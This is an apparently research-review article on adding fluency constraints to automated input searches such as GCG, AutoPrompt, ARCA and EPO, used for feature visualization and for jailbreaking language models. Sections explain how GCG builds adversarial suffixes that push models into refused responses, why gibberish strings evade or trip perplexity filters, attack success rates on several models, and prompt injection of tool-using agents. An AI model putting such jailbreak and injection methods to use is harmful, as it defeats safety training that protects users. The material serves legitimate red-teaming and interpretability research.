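# Fluency constraints when searching for inputs that elicit language model behaviors

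## Why a search for inputs needs a preference for natural text

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers usually choose the text and observe the model's response. In automated input search, they instead choose the response, and an algorithm searches for a text that elicits it while the model's weights stay fixed. The model under study is the *target model*, and *elicitation strength* is the degree to which a text elicits the chosen response.

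Algorithms that maximize only elicitation strength usually return gibberish. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe the typical result as an incoherent mix of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. Many methods therefore include a *fluency constraint*, which is any technique that steers the search toward natural text.

Researchers may search for inputs that produce a particular output. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave to learn its weaknesses. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) formulate automated red-teaming as a search for a prompt *x* and an output *o* that together score highly on an objective φ(*x*, *o*). The model must produce *o* from *x* when it picks the most likely next word at each step. One of their objectives rewards French words in the prompt and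 English words in the output. Using it, the search found prompts that make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, switch from French to English. The best-known target of such searches is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give a response it was trained to refuse.

The target response can also be inside the model. Feature visualization searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) prefer the older nickname "dreaming" because text isn't visual. They note that dreaming and jailbreak searches differ mainly in whether the target is inside the model or in its output. They built their dreaming method on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a token-swapping search first developed as a jailbreak attack.

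A searcher's options depend on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, the searcher can read the model's weights and activations and compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the score. With *black-box* access, the searcher can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, includes the attacker's access and knowledge among its criteria for classifying attacks. Gradient-based dreaming needs white-box access, but attackers sometimes don't need that access to the system they are targeting. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that a jailbreak crafted on an open model often works on a commercial one too.

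For internal features, a researcher can avoid gibberish by running the model over a large corpus of natural text and keeping the passages that activate the feature most. But natural examples also contain whatever usually accompanies the thing of interest. If a neuron fires on a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph alone cannot show whether the grass matters. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue for synthetic images. Scanning a corpus also takes a lot of compute, which is worthwhile only when the scan covers thousands of features rather than a few.

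### The precedent from images

Image researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can compute how each pixel should change to raise a neuron's activation, adjust the pixels slightly, and repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that, with nothing else to guide it, this process produces an image full of noise and fine, senseless patterns to which the network responds strongly. Carefully tuning the step size does not fix this. They could not fully explain the patterns, but they suspect the operations that shrink the image from layer to layer in a vision network, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues offer a more general explanation. The set of possible images is so large that it contains "fooling" images, which activate a neuron without resembling anything the neuron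 learned to detect.

The remedy was a *prior*, a built-in preference for images like those that occur in the world. Olah and colleagues place the options on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to plain dataset search. The mildest methods penalize high frequencies, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at each step. Both suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes accumulate. Yosinski and colleagues had already found in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) that combining several simple regularizers gave clearly more recognizable pictures.

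Learned priors constrain the search most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained it in earlier work. The team searched over codes rather than pixels, maximizing the target neuron's activation minus a small penalty on the size of the code, and clipped each entry of the code to a range typical of real images. The search could therefore reach only images that the generator can produce. The results looked almost real, and a generator trained on photographs of objects still worked on a network trained to classify places. They also report no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was, so a searcher can't judge from activation alone whether a person will be able to make sense of the result.

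A follow-up by much the same group put the idea into the language of probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write the joint probability of an image *x* and a label *y* as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The factor *p*(*y* | *x*) is high when the classifier gives the image the chosen label, and *p*(*x*) is high when the image is plausible, whatever its label. At each step, the method moves the image along a weighted sum of the gradients of the two factors' logarithms and adds a little noise. Setting the weight on *p*(*x*) to zero recovers the old unconstrained search, which produces fooling images.

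Olah and colleagues warn that with a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the model under study and which came from the prior. A strong enough prior amounts to searching the dataset again, which brings back the misleading correlations that optimization was supposed to remove. The dispute over fluency in text largely repeats these concerns about strong priors.

### Early attempts on text

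This program was awkward to apply to language because text, unlike an image, can't be changed gradually. A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate steps between the word "green" and the word "red", as there are between a green pixel and a red one.

Inside the model, however, each token becomes an *embedding*, a vector of continuous numbers, so the image method can be applied to embeddings. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. The optimized vectors were far from those of real words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest real embedding, where 1 would mean the same direction. When each vector was replaced with its nearest word, the resulting inputs did not produce competitive activations.

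Their better method keeps the search close to real words. At each position the input starts as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with positive weights that sum to one. The program adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides by a temperature τ, and renormalizes with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{\log p_0 + g}{\tau}\right]$$

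Here *p*₀ is the current mixture and *g* is noise from the Gumbel distribution, hence the name *Gumbel-softmax*. At high temperature the mixture is smooth and gradients can adjust it. As the temperature falls, the weight at each position concentrates on a single word.

Poerner and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the model predicted the next word, and the other half predicted the visual features of the scene. In both halves, Gumbel-softmax found inputs with higher activations than corpus search did, by wide and statistically significant margins. For one neuron in the visual half, the best five words in the corpus were "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimized input was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", at 64.46 (the misspelling comes from the model's dictionary). The optimized string is unnatural,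 but it still clearly links the neuron to food. Optimization also showed a broader range of associations for a neuron tied to the word "race". The top corpus passage was about horses, while the optimized one also brought in motorcycles.

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) applied the same method to BERT, a larger language model that Google published in 2018, but it did not work reliably. Although each search started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, it found sentences with higher activations for only some neurons. Even successful runs, such as one that raised an activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, soon turned the sentence into gibberish. The search succeeded less often when it could change more words.

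To find out why, Bäuerle and Wexler let the search change a single word and compared its choice with an exhaustive check of the vocabulary. In one case the best word was "hands", but it dropped out of the mixture early as the temperature fell, and the search ended up choosing among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case the neuron responded to "for" but barely to the words nearest to "for" in embedding space, so there was no gradient for the search to follow. The method did comparatively well at the easier task of recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially in the early layers.

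Most later methods searched over tokens directly instead of over continuous mixtures of them, which ensured that the result consisted of real tokens. Jain and colleagues estimated that one such method, GCG, takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on vision models. These searches can still return gibberish made of real tokens.

### A probability for every string

The image generator that Nguyen and colleagues used gives no probability for an image, and the learned prior in their follow-up gives only a gradient, the direction in which an image would become more plausible. Text has an advantage here because a language model can compute a probability for any string. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about noticing three guys standing on the sidewalk, which a language model rates as far more probable than the same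 words in scrambled order. The model computes this probability using the chain rule, multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

Products of this kind shrink as texts grow, so researchers take logarithms and average. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the *cross-entropy* is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

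in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Perplexity* is its exponential:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = e^{H(x)}.$$

Lower cross-entropy or perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 40 tokens at each step. The *scoring model* supplies the probabilities. It may be the target model itself, in which case the cross-entropy is often called self-cross-entropy.

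A cross-entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary text scores. Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of slices of the Pile, the public corpus used to train their target model, Pythia. Slices of 12 tokens averaged 3.7 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Position among 12-token slices of the Pile | Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7 | about 40 |
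| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | about 121 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | about 365 |

Each equal step in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by the same factor, here about three. The values are higher than typical perplexities for whole documents because a 12-token slice gives the model little context to predict from. Thompson and colleagues treat text with a cross-entropy under 6 nats as reasonably within the range of the training text.

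One of their searches looked for a prompt after which Pythia's most likely next token is "dog", and rejected any prompt that contained the word. It found "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which has a perplexity of 91, or about 4.5 nats, less than one standard deviation above the mean. It also found `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The`, which elicits "dog" much more strongly but has a perplexity of 18,840, or 9.8 nats, more than five standard deviations above the mean. A scoring model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give every string 10.8 nats.

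The same arithmetic explains why the search produces gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ strings of 12 tokens. A string at or below 5.9 nats per token has a probability of at least *e*^(−70.8). Since the probabilities of all the strings sum to one, at most about 6 × 10³⁰ strings can be that probable. Even passably ordinary text therefore makes up less than one part in 10²⁵ of the space. An optimizer without a preference for natural text will almost certainly leave that region if anything outside it scores higher.

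The image priors have counterparts for text. The counterpart of the frequency penalty is a *fluency penalty*, a term in the search objective that lowers the score of text with high cross-entropy. Both penalize parts of the input that fit poorly with their surroundings, and both also penalize some legitimate content. The frequency penalty blurs real edges, and a fluency penalty will probably lower the score of rare names and odd but sensible phrases.

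For text, the equivalent of the learned image generator is a language model that proposes the text. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) use one partway through a search. They freeze the tokens that contribute most to the activation and have a second language model fill in the rest, which makes the string more fluent again.

Transformation robustness carries over least well from images to text. The nearest equivalent of a slight rotation is a paraphrase. Jain and colleagues use paraphrase as a defense, rewording each incoming prompt in the hope of breaking an attack string while preserving an ordinary request. Paraphrase is harder to use inside a search because a small change in wording can change the model's response more than a small rotation would. A vision network still recognizes a dog rotated by two degrees, but replacing "for" with one of its closest neighbors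 was enough to stop a neuron in BERT from activating.

Using an explicit probability also creates a risk, because the optimizer can raise the probability without making the text more natural. Graham and colleagues caution that very low cross-entropy often means a text merely repeats the same word.

### Why anyone wants fluent inputs

Graham and colleagues start from the premise that fluent inputs are harder to detect, more revealing of the underlying mechanisms, and more likely to occur in deployment. These three claims need separate evidence, since an input can satisfy one and fail the others.

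Detection matters when someone is trying to get an input past a defense, either as an attacker or to test the defense. Attack research on images long required changes too small for a person to notice. Jain and colleagues see little reason to apply that rule to language models, because people do not check the inputs. A program can check them, though, and strings from an unconstrained search have such high perplexity that a simple threshold may catch them. Avoiding detection is not a reason to prefer natural text in feature visualization, because nobody is filtering the researcher's own prompts, as Cardoso and colleagues observe.

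One reason to prefer natural text, as image research would suggest, is that it should be easier to interpret. A person has to infer what the feature responds to by looking at the optimized input, and readable text ought to help. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models were slower but gave prompts that people could understand better. The string of food words doesn't fit this view well, since its meaning is obvious even though it is disfluent.

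Poerner and colleagues made an argument against corpus search that is also a deeper objection to fluency constraints. A corpus contains little ungrammatical text, so a neuron may appear to have learned syntax only because it has hardly been tested on anything else. When they optimized inputs freely, they found that the visual half of their model mostly ignored function words such as "a" and "under". A fluency constraint would have put those words back into the inputs and might have hidden the finding.

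Cardoso and colleagues add that fluency may matter more in a search that targets a model's output than in one that targets an internal feature. A model can reach a given output by several internal routes, and fluency might help exclude those that don't interest the researcher. A search that targets an internal feature already specifies where in the model to look. They also suggest that a fluency penalty might keep the optimizer from getting stuck in poor solutions, which would be a reason to use it during the search even if no one cared how the final text read.

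How likely an input is to occur in real use matters most to people who test a model before release. Jones and colleagues want to find failures that are rare in training data but could appear once many people use the system. A string of symbols that no user will ever type is weak evidence about such failures, though it still reveals a weakness in a model that must withstand deliberate attackers, who can type anything. Real use also includes untidy text. Thompson and colleagues found a neuron that responds to "for example" and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which many users will eventually type.

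Cross-entropy is an indirect measure of what users send. The "animaux" prompt scores within one standard deviation of ordinary text, but users seem unlikely to write it.

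## How gradient-guided token search works

GCG searches over real tokens and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to test. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced it as a jailbreak attack. The attack adds a string of tokens to a request and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. The same procedure works for any objective that has a gradient.

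### One iteration

Write the prompt as *x* and the target output as *y*. The search tries to minimize a loss, here the negative log-probability of the target output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

For an internal feature, the loss is the negative of the activation. One iteration has five steps.

1. Write each token of the prompt as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, all zeros except for a 1 at the token in use. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the same embedding as looking the token up in a table. A lookup has no derivative, but a multiplication does.
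2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then backpropagate, which means working backward through the model to find how the loss changes with each number that went into it. The result is one gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative entries. These are the swaps that should lower the loss most.
4. Build a batch of candidate prompts. Each one differs from the current prompt at a single random position, where a random token from that position's shortlist replaces the old one.
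5. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

Without the shortlist, testing every single-token swap across 12 positions and 50,000 tokens would take about 600,000 forward passes per iteration. Thompson and colleagues used 32 candidates per prompt, drawn from shortlists of 512 tokens, and ran 300 iterations. In Zou and colleagues' pseudocode, each iteration replaces the current prompt with the best candidate, even if that candidate has a higher loss. To find a single string that works on many requests, the same program adds up the losses and gradients over all of them.

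The selected tokens must also stay the same when they are converted to text and tokenized again. If the tokenizer splits the text differently, the effect may disappear. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, therefore discard any candidate whose tokens change.

### Why the gradient only estimates a swap's effect

The gradient is a slope at the current prompt. To predict the loss after replacing the token at position *i* with token *v*, the search extends that slope in a straight line:

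$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,x_i}}$$

Here *e*ᵢ,ᵥ is the one-hot entry for token *v* at position *i*, and *x*ᵢ is the token already there. The last term is the same for every replacement at that position, so GCG can rank tokens by their gradient entries alone.

A toy example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose the prompt is one token, the vocabulary has five tokens, and each token's embedding is a single number *z*. The loss is the smaller of (*z* − 2)² + 1 and (*z* + 3)², so it has a local minimum of 1 at *z* = 2 and a global minimum of 0 at *z* = −3. The current token is "moss", at *z* = 0, where the loss is 5 and the slope is −4. Each token's gradient entry is the slope times its embedding.

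| Token | Embedding | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moss (current) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| lamp | 5 | −20 | −15 | 10 |
| river | 2 | −8 | −3 | 1 |
| green | 1 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| seven | −3 | 12 | 17 | 0 |

The gradient ranks "lamp" first, but choosing it would double the loss. Its estimate of −15 is impossible because this loss never falls below zero. With a shortlist of two, the program tests "lamp" and "river" exactly and keeps "river". It doesn't test "seven", the best token, because the gradient ranks it last. The slope at "river" is zero, so all five tokens get the same estimate, and the search will reach "seven" only if that token is shortlisted by chance.

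*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to distance, because a straight-line estimate is most accurate near the starting point and most replacement tokens lie far from the current one. Its program looks for glitch tokens, which a model handles so badly that it can't even repeat them. The program considers only the 32 nearest neighbors of the current token and computes exact values for the 8 most promising. This makes the estimates more reliable, but it would work poorly for cases like the BERT neuron that responded to "for" and barely to the words around it.

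### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate several years before today's chatbots to fool a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. One forward and one backward pass gave an estimate for every possible character change. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

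HotFlip had no fluency term. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't need one for character swaps, because people read through typos easily. But swapping whole words can change a text's meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. They therefore allowed a word swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The rules protect meaning and grammar rather than probability, but the result is an early sign of how much a search's success rate can fall when the text has to stay sensible.

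Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added the exact check in *AutoPrompt*. Their program picks one position, shortlists *k* tokens by gradient, runs the model on each and keeps the best. They used it to find out what language models already know. To judge whether a film review was positive, the best prompt for RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with this prompt, against 85.2% with a sensible one they wrote by hand. AutoPrompt had no fluency term either, and the words it added don't form a readable phrase.

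ARCA, the algorithm Jones and colleagues used for their automated audits, was the first of these methods to include a fluency term. They also worried that the gradient estimate gets worse farther from the current token, but their remedy was the opposite of GlitchMiner's. ARCA averages gradients computed at several random tokens, which should describe the whole vocabulary better than a single gradient at the current token. In one test, it searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a given three-token comment. Among the comments that at least one run elicited, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and a Gumbel-softmax method 4%. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt to the averaging.

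ARCA's fluency term is the prompt's negative cross-entropy, taken from an earlier attack by Guo and colleagues. The experiments that measure success rates omit this term. The experiments meant to find prompts that a person could learn something from include it, with weights of 0.5 and 1, and sometimes also fix the opening words to something like "She said".

GCG went back to an objective without a fluency term. Its main change from AutoPrompt is that it draws candidates from all positions at once instead of choosing one position in advance. Zou and colleagues found that this performed much better for the same number of forward passes. Against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, GCG elicited the exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Those results made GCG the standard starting point for later work, though they describe a 2023 model.

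### Why the result is gibberish

The loss contains *p*(*y* | *x*) but not *p*(*x*), the factor that kept optimized images plausible. The search therefore doesn't favor a sentence over an incoherent string of word fragments with the same loss, and natural strings are too rare for it to find one by chance.

Starting from a natural sentence probably doesn't keep the input fluent for long. The program draws replacements at random from shortlists of hundreds of tokens, few of which fit the words around them. Twelve accepted swaps can replace every token in a 12-token sentence. Each swap also makes the neighboring tokens less predictable, which leaves less natural context for later tokens to fit.

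Jones and colleagues found that some target models yield more natural prompts than others. They ran ARCA without a fluency term on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, a larger and better model, and used GPT-3 to measure the log-perplexity of the prompts. The prompts found on GPT-J scored 0.6 to 5 points lower, depending on their length. Two models are too few to show that better models generally yield more natural prompts. When Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a far more capable model from 2025, the strings that worked were still gibberish.

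### How good the gradient's ranking is

Cardoso and colleagues measured the noise in the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They targeted *SAE latents*, which are feature directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many rarely active parts. They replayed saved GCG runs for 50 latents, drew new swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, and recorded which swaps raised the latent's activation.

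The improving swaps were spread almost evenly over those 1,024 ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to whether a shortlisted swap will help, though it occasionally places an unusually good one near the top.

The gradient ranking also works better across the whole vocabulary than within the shortlist. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the entire vocabulary, improvements came more often from the better-ranked regions. They also tried swapping in tokens that the model itself predicted would fit at that position. Many of the swaps that helped had good gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom of the ranking. GCG would hardly ever test those tokens, and since ordinary text needs punctuation, this may add a little to the gibberish.

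GCG can tolerate a noisy ranking because it uses the exact loss to make the final choice. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced the true gradient with a prediction from a linear regression on the model's hidden state and kept the rest of GCG unchanged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests, the predicted gradient did about as well as the true one (50.9% against 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% against 17.2% on Llama-2-7B). Random strings without any search did much worse, at 5.9% and 8.1%. The results don't include a search that proposes tokens at random and still checks them exactly, so we can't tell how much of GCG's success comes from the gradient and how much from testing many candidates.

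### Local optima and starting points

Even with better estimates, GCG could get stuck because it changes one token at a time. Suppose a feature responds only to a two-word phrase. If neither word raises the activation alone, adding just one of them doesn't improve the prompt. The search has then reached a *local optimum*, a prompt that no single swap improves although much better prompts exist.

The result of a run therefore depends partly on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents from Gemma's last three layers, chosen to favor difficult ones. Runs from the same starting prompt differed only in their random draws, yet the median gap between the best and worst of them was 20% of the highest activation found in a text corpus.

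The starting prompt also mattered, though less than one might expect. Cardoso and colleagues compared a prompt written by the model with a string of random tokens, and the model-written prompt did better in 62% of configurations. They chose the prompts with the best and worst average results of six in an earlier benchmark, so the comparison already favored the model-written one. They also tested only one prompt of each kind, so the result is decent evidence that starting points matter but only weak evidence that natural text is a good place to start.

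Thompson and colleagues ran their extension of GCG 60 times, from different random prompts, on the neuron that responds to "for example". The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly everything that activated the neuron above 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts also activated it at levels below 5. A researcher who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron detects.

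The usual protection is to run several searches in parallel or restart them. Thompson and colleagues cut their population of prompts back to a single member every 30 iterations and let it grow again. The fronts got worse at first but were typically better than before within 10 iterations. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with a gradient-free beam search that builds a prompt by adding likely next tokens. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 latents, but the beam search did slightly better in the last layers. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them in their own method, ADAPT.

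### How GCG fares on newer models

GCG's success on the chatbots of 2023 has not carried over evenly to later models. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack gets the target model to give a response it was trained to withhold. This figure depends heavily on how the replies are judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report that GCG scored 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. Many older studies used the phrase check, so their rates are probably too high.

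| Target model | GCG success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | Ciosek and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | Ciosek and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | Ciosek and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | Tan and colleagues |

The two groups used different requests and settings, so only rows from the same source are comparable. Tan and colleagues think that larger models resist better because their loss has a more complicated shape. But size can't be the only factor. In the tests by Ciosek and colleagues, the largest model, Llama-2-7B, ranked in the middle, and Qwen3-4B resisted ten times better than Qwen2.5-3B, which is nearly the same size. These models also differ in safety training, and neither study separates its effect from that of size.

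A low success rate can also mean that effective strings exist but the search failed to find them. Ciosek and colleagues attacked the same models by adjusting the embeddings directly, which avoids searching over discrete tokens. Ten gradient steps succeeded on 35.6% of the requests that Qwen3-4B refused when asked plainly. Some of the gap between this rate and the token search's rate probably reflects the difficulty of searching over tokens. But the adjusted embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so there may be no string that has the same effect.

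GCG can find a string that meets its optimization objective but doesn't elicit the intended behavior. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) includes a test of a single GCG string, optimized over 25 requests, on several models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.286 on those requests, while Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.049 and 0.026. The Qwen models complied, but wrote about Marvel characters and fitness tips. Zou and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem, and made the target opening restate the request because a search for agreement alone could find a string that changes the subject.

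GCG also does worse than a gradient-free method when the target is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as email. Hofer and colleagues planted instructions in material the agent would read and counted how often it carried them out. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search in which another language model writes and revises the candidates succeeded 45.2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rate to unstable optimization under a reasonable computing budget. This is plausible given the noise that Cardoso and colleagues measured, but the other method also used GPT-5 to write its candidates, which were coherent English from the start.

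## Adding a fluency penalty to the objective

The most direct way to keep a search near natural text is to put the prompt's own probability back into the objective. Write *f*(*x*) for the elicitation strength of a prompt *x*, such as a neuron's activation, and *H*(*x*) for its mean cross-entropy under the scoring model. The search then maximizes

$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

where the weight λ (lambda) is zero or positive. ARCA used a penalty of this kind with a weight fixed in advance. Thompson and colleagues search at several weights simultaneously, and they named their extension of GCG Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO).

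### What the weight means

The weight λ sets how much elicitation strength the search will trade for a one-nat drop in cross-entropy. If λ is 2, a swap that lowers a neuron's activation by 1 and the cross-entropy by 0.6 nats changes the score by −1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.2, so it counts as an improvement. At λ = 0, the objective is the same as GCG's. As λ grows, *f* matters less, and the search approaches the most predictable string of the given length, regardless of its effect on the target model.

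If *f* is the log-probability of a target output, one value of λ has a special meaning. The cross-entropy is an average over *n* tokens, so the log-probability of the whole prompt is −*nH*(*x*). Setting λ = *n* therefore gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x, y),$$

the joint probability that image researchers had used. For a 12-token prompt that would mean a weight of 12. Searchers mostly use smaller weights, which favor elicitation strength more than the joint probability would.

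The penalty also affects which tokens the search shortlists. Replacing a token changes the cross-entropy because the new token has its own probability given the words before it, and because it changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. The scoring model computes the new token's probability for the entire vocabulary whenever it reads the prompt, so that part needs no estimate. The effect on later tokens is predicted with the same unreliable linear estimate as the activation. Thompson and colleagues take one gradient of the whole penalized objective. They thought handling the fluency term separately, as an attack called AutoDAN does, would probably be more reliable, but it would have added another setting to tune.

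The scoring model can differ from the target model, but both must use the same tokenizer so that their gradients can be added for each possible token swap. For simplicity, Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B as both.

### Why one weight does not suit every target

The right weight depends partly on how fluent the text needs to be and partly on the scale of *f*. Cardoso and colleagues found that the highest activations in a text corpus vary across SAE latents and are typically much larger in Gemma's later layers, so a weight that dominates the search for a weakly activating latent may hardly affect the search for a strongly activating one.

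Rescaling each target would remove the difference in units, but targets also differ in how much strength they gain from less fluent text. The frontiers that Thompson and colleagues published for six neurons in Pythia-12B make this visible. Each frontier lists the best prompts from one run, from the most fluent to the most strongly activating. Applying λ = 1 to each list and taking the highest-scoring prompt gives these results:

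| Layer of the neuron | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.71 | 549 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 112 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 4.61 | 57 | 4.0 |
| 17 | 2.84 | 66 | 4.2 |
| 22 | 4.84 | 378 | 5.9 |
| 27 | 2.66 | 38 | 3.6 |

The weight selects text about as predictable as an average slice of the Pile for the neuron in layer 27, but text more than two standard deviations less predictable than average for the neuron in layer 2. The neuron in layer 12 already activates at 4.61 on fairly ordinary text, so less fluent text can increase its activation only a little. Differences in activation scale can't explain the gap between layers 2 and 12, because the two neurons reach almost the same maximum on their frontiers, 6.71 and 6.78. Some of the differences between neurons are probably due to chance, since each neuron had only one run, but a researcher could not have predicted them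 before running the search.

### How EPO searches at several weights

EPO keeps a population of *M* prompts, with one slot for each of *M* weights. A run goes as follows.

1. Fill the slots with prompts of *n* tokens, either random or supplied by the researcher.
2. Make *r* children from each prompt by single-token swaps, as in GCG, but shortlist the tokens by the gradient of that slot's penalized objective.
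3. Run the model on all *M* × *r* children and record the elicitation strength and cross-entropy of each.
4. For each weight, take the child with the highest penalized score from the whole pool and put it in that weight's slot.
5. Repeat from step 2, and restart the population at regular intervals.

Step 4 adds almost no computation, because once a child's elicitation strength and cross-entropy have been calculated, its score under any weight is simple arithmetic. A child of the prompt in one slot can also be selected for another slot, so a useful word found under a weight that favors activation can spread to the more fluent prompts.

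The selection is *with replacement*, so one child can fill several slots. When Thompson and colleagues limited each child to one slot, the results were substantially worse, probably because the best child for one weight is often also the best for the next, so the limit left some slots with worse prompts.

Each restart keeps only the prompt that scores best under a randomly drawn fluency weight λ. The draw is uniform between 0.667 and 6, which excludes the most extreme weights in the population, so the remaining prompt is usually a compromise between fluency and how strongly it elicits the target behavior. With a population of one prompt and λ = 0, the basic algorithm reduces to GCG.

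Thompson and colleagues used random starting prompts of 12 tokens and ran 300 iterations. Their eight weights were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. With 32 children per prompt, the program tested 256 candidates per iteration, or about 77,000 in a full run. A full run took around 200 seconds on one workstation graphics card.

They did not tune these settings systematically, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text when the settings are poor. The length of the shortlist matters in particular. Reducing it from 512 tokens to 32 made the search converge faster but gave much less fluent prompts. Perhaps most of the tokens with the best gradient estimates raise the activation but don't fit the sentence, and the tokens that do both are further down the list.

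### Reading a Pareto frontier

A prompt is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other prompt found is better on fluency or elicitation strength without being worse on the other. EPO returns a list of such prompts, and the researcher chooses among them after the run.

Thompson and colleagues demonstrated this with searches like the one for "dog", in which a prompt must make a target token the most likely next token without containing it. When prompts were allowed to contain the target, the search often produced ones that just repeated it. The objective was the target's logit minus the logit of the most likely alternative, where a *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. A difference of *d* means that the target is *e*ᵈ times as likely as that alternative.

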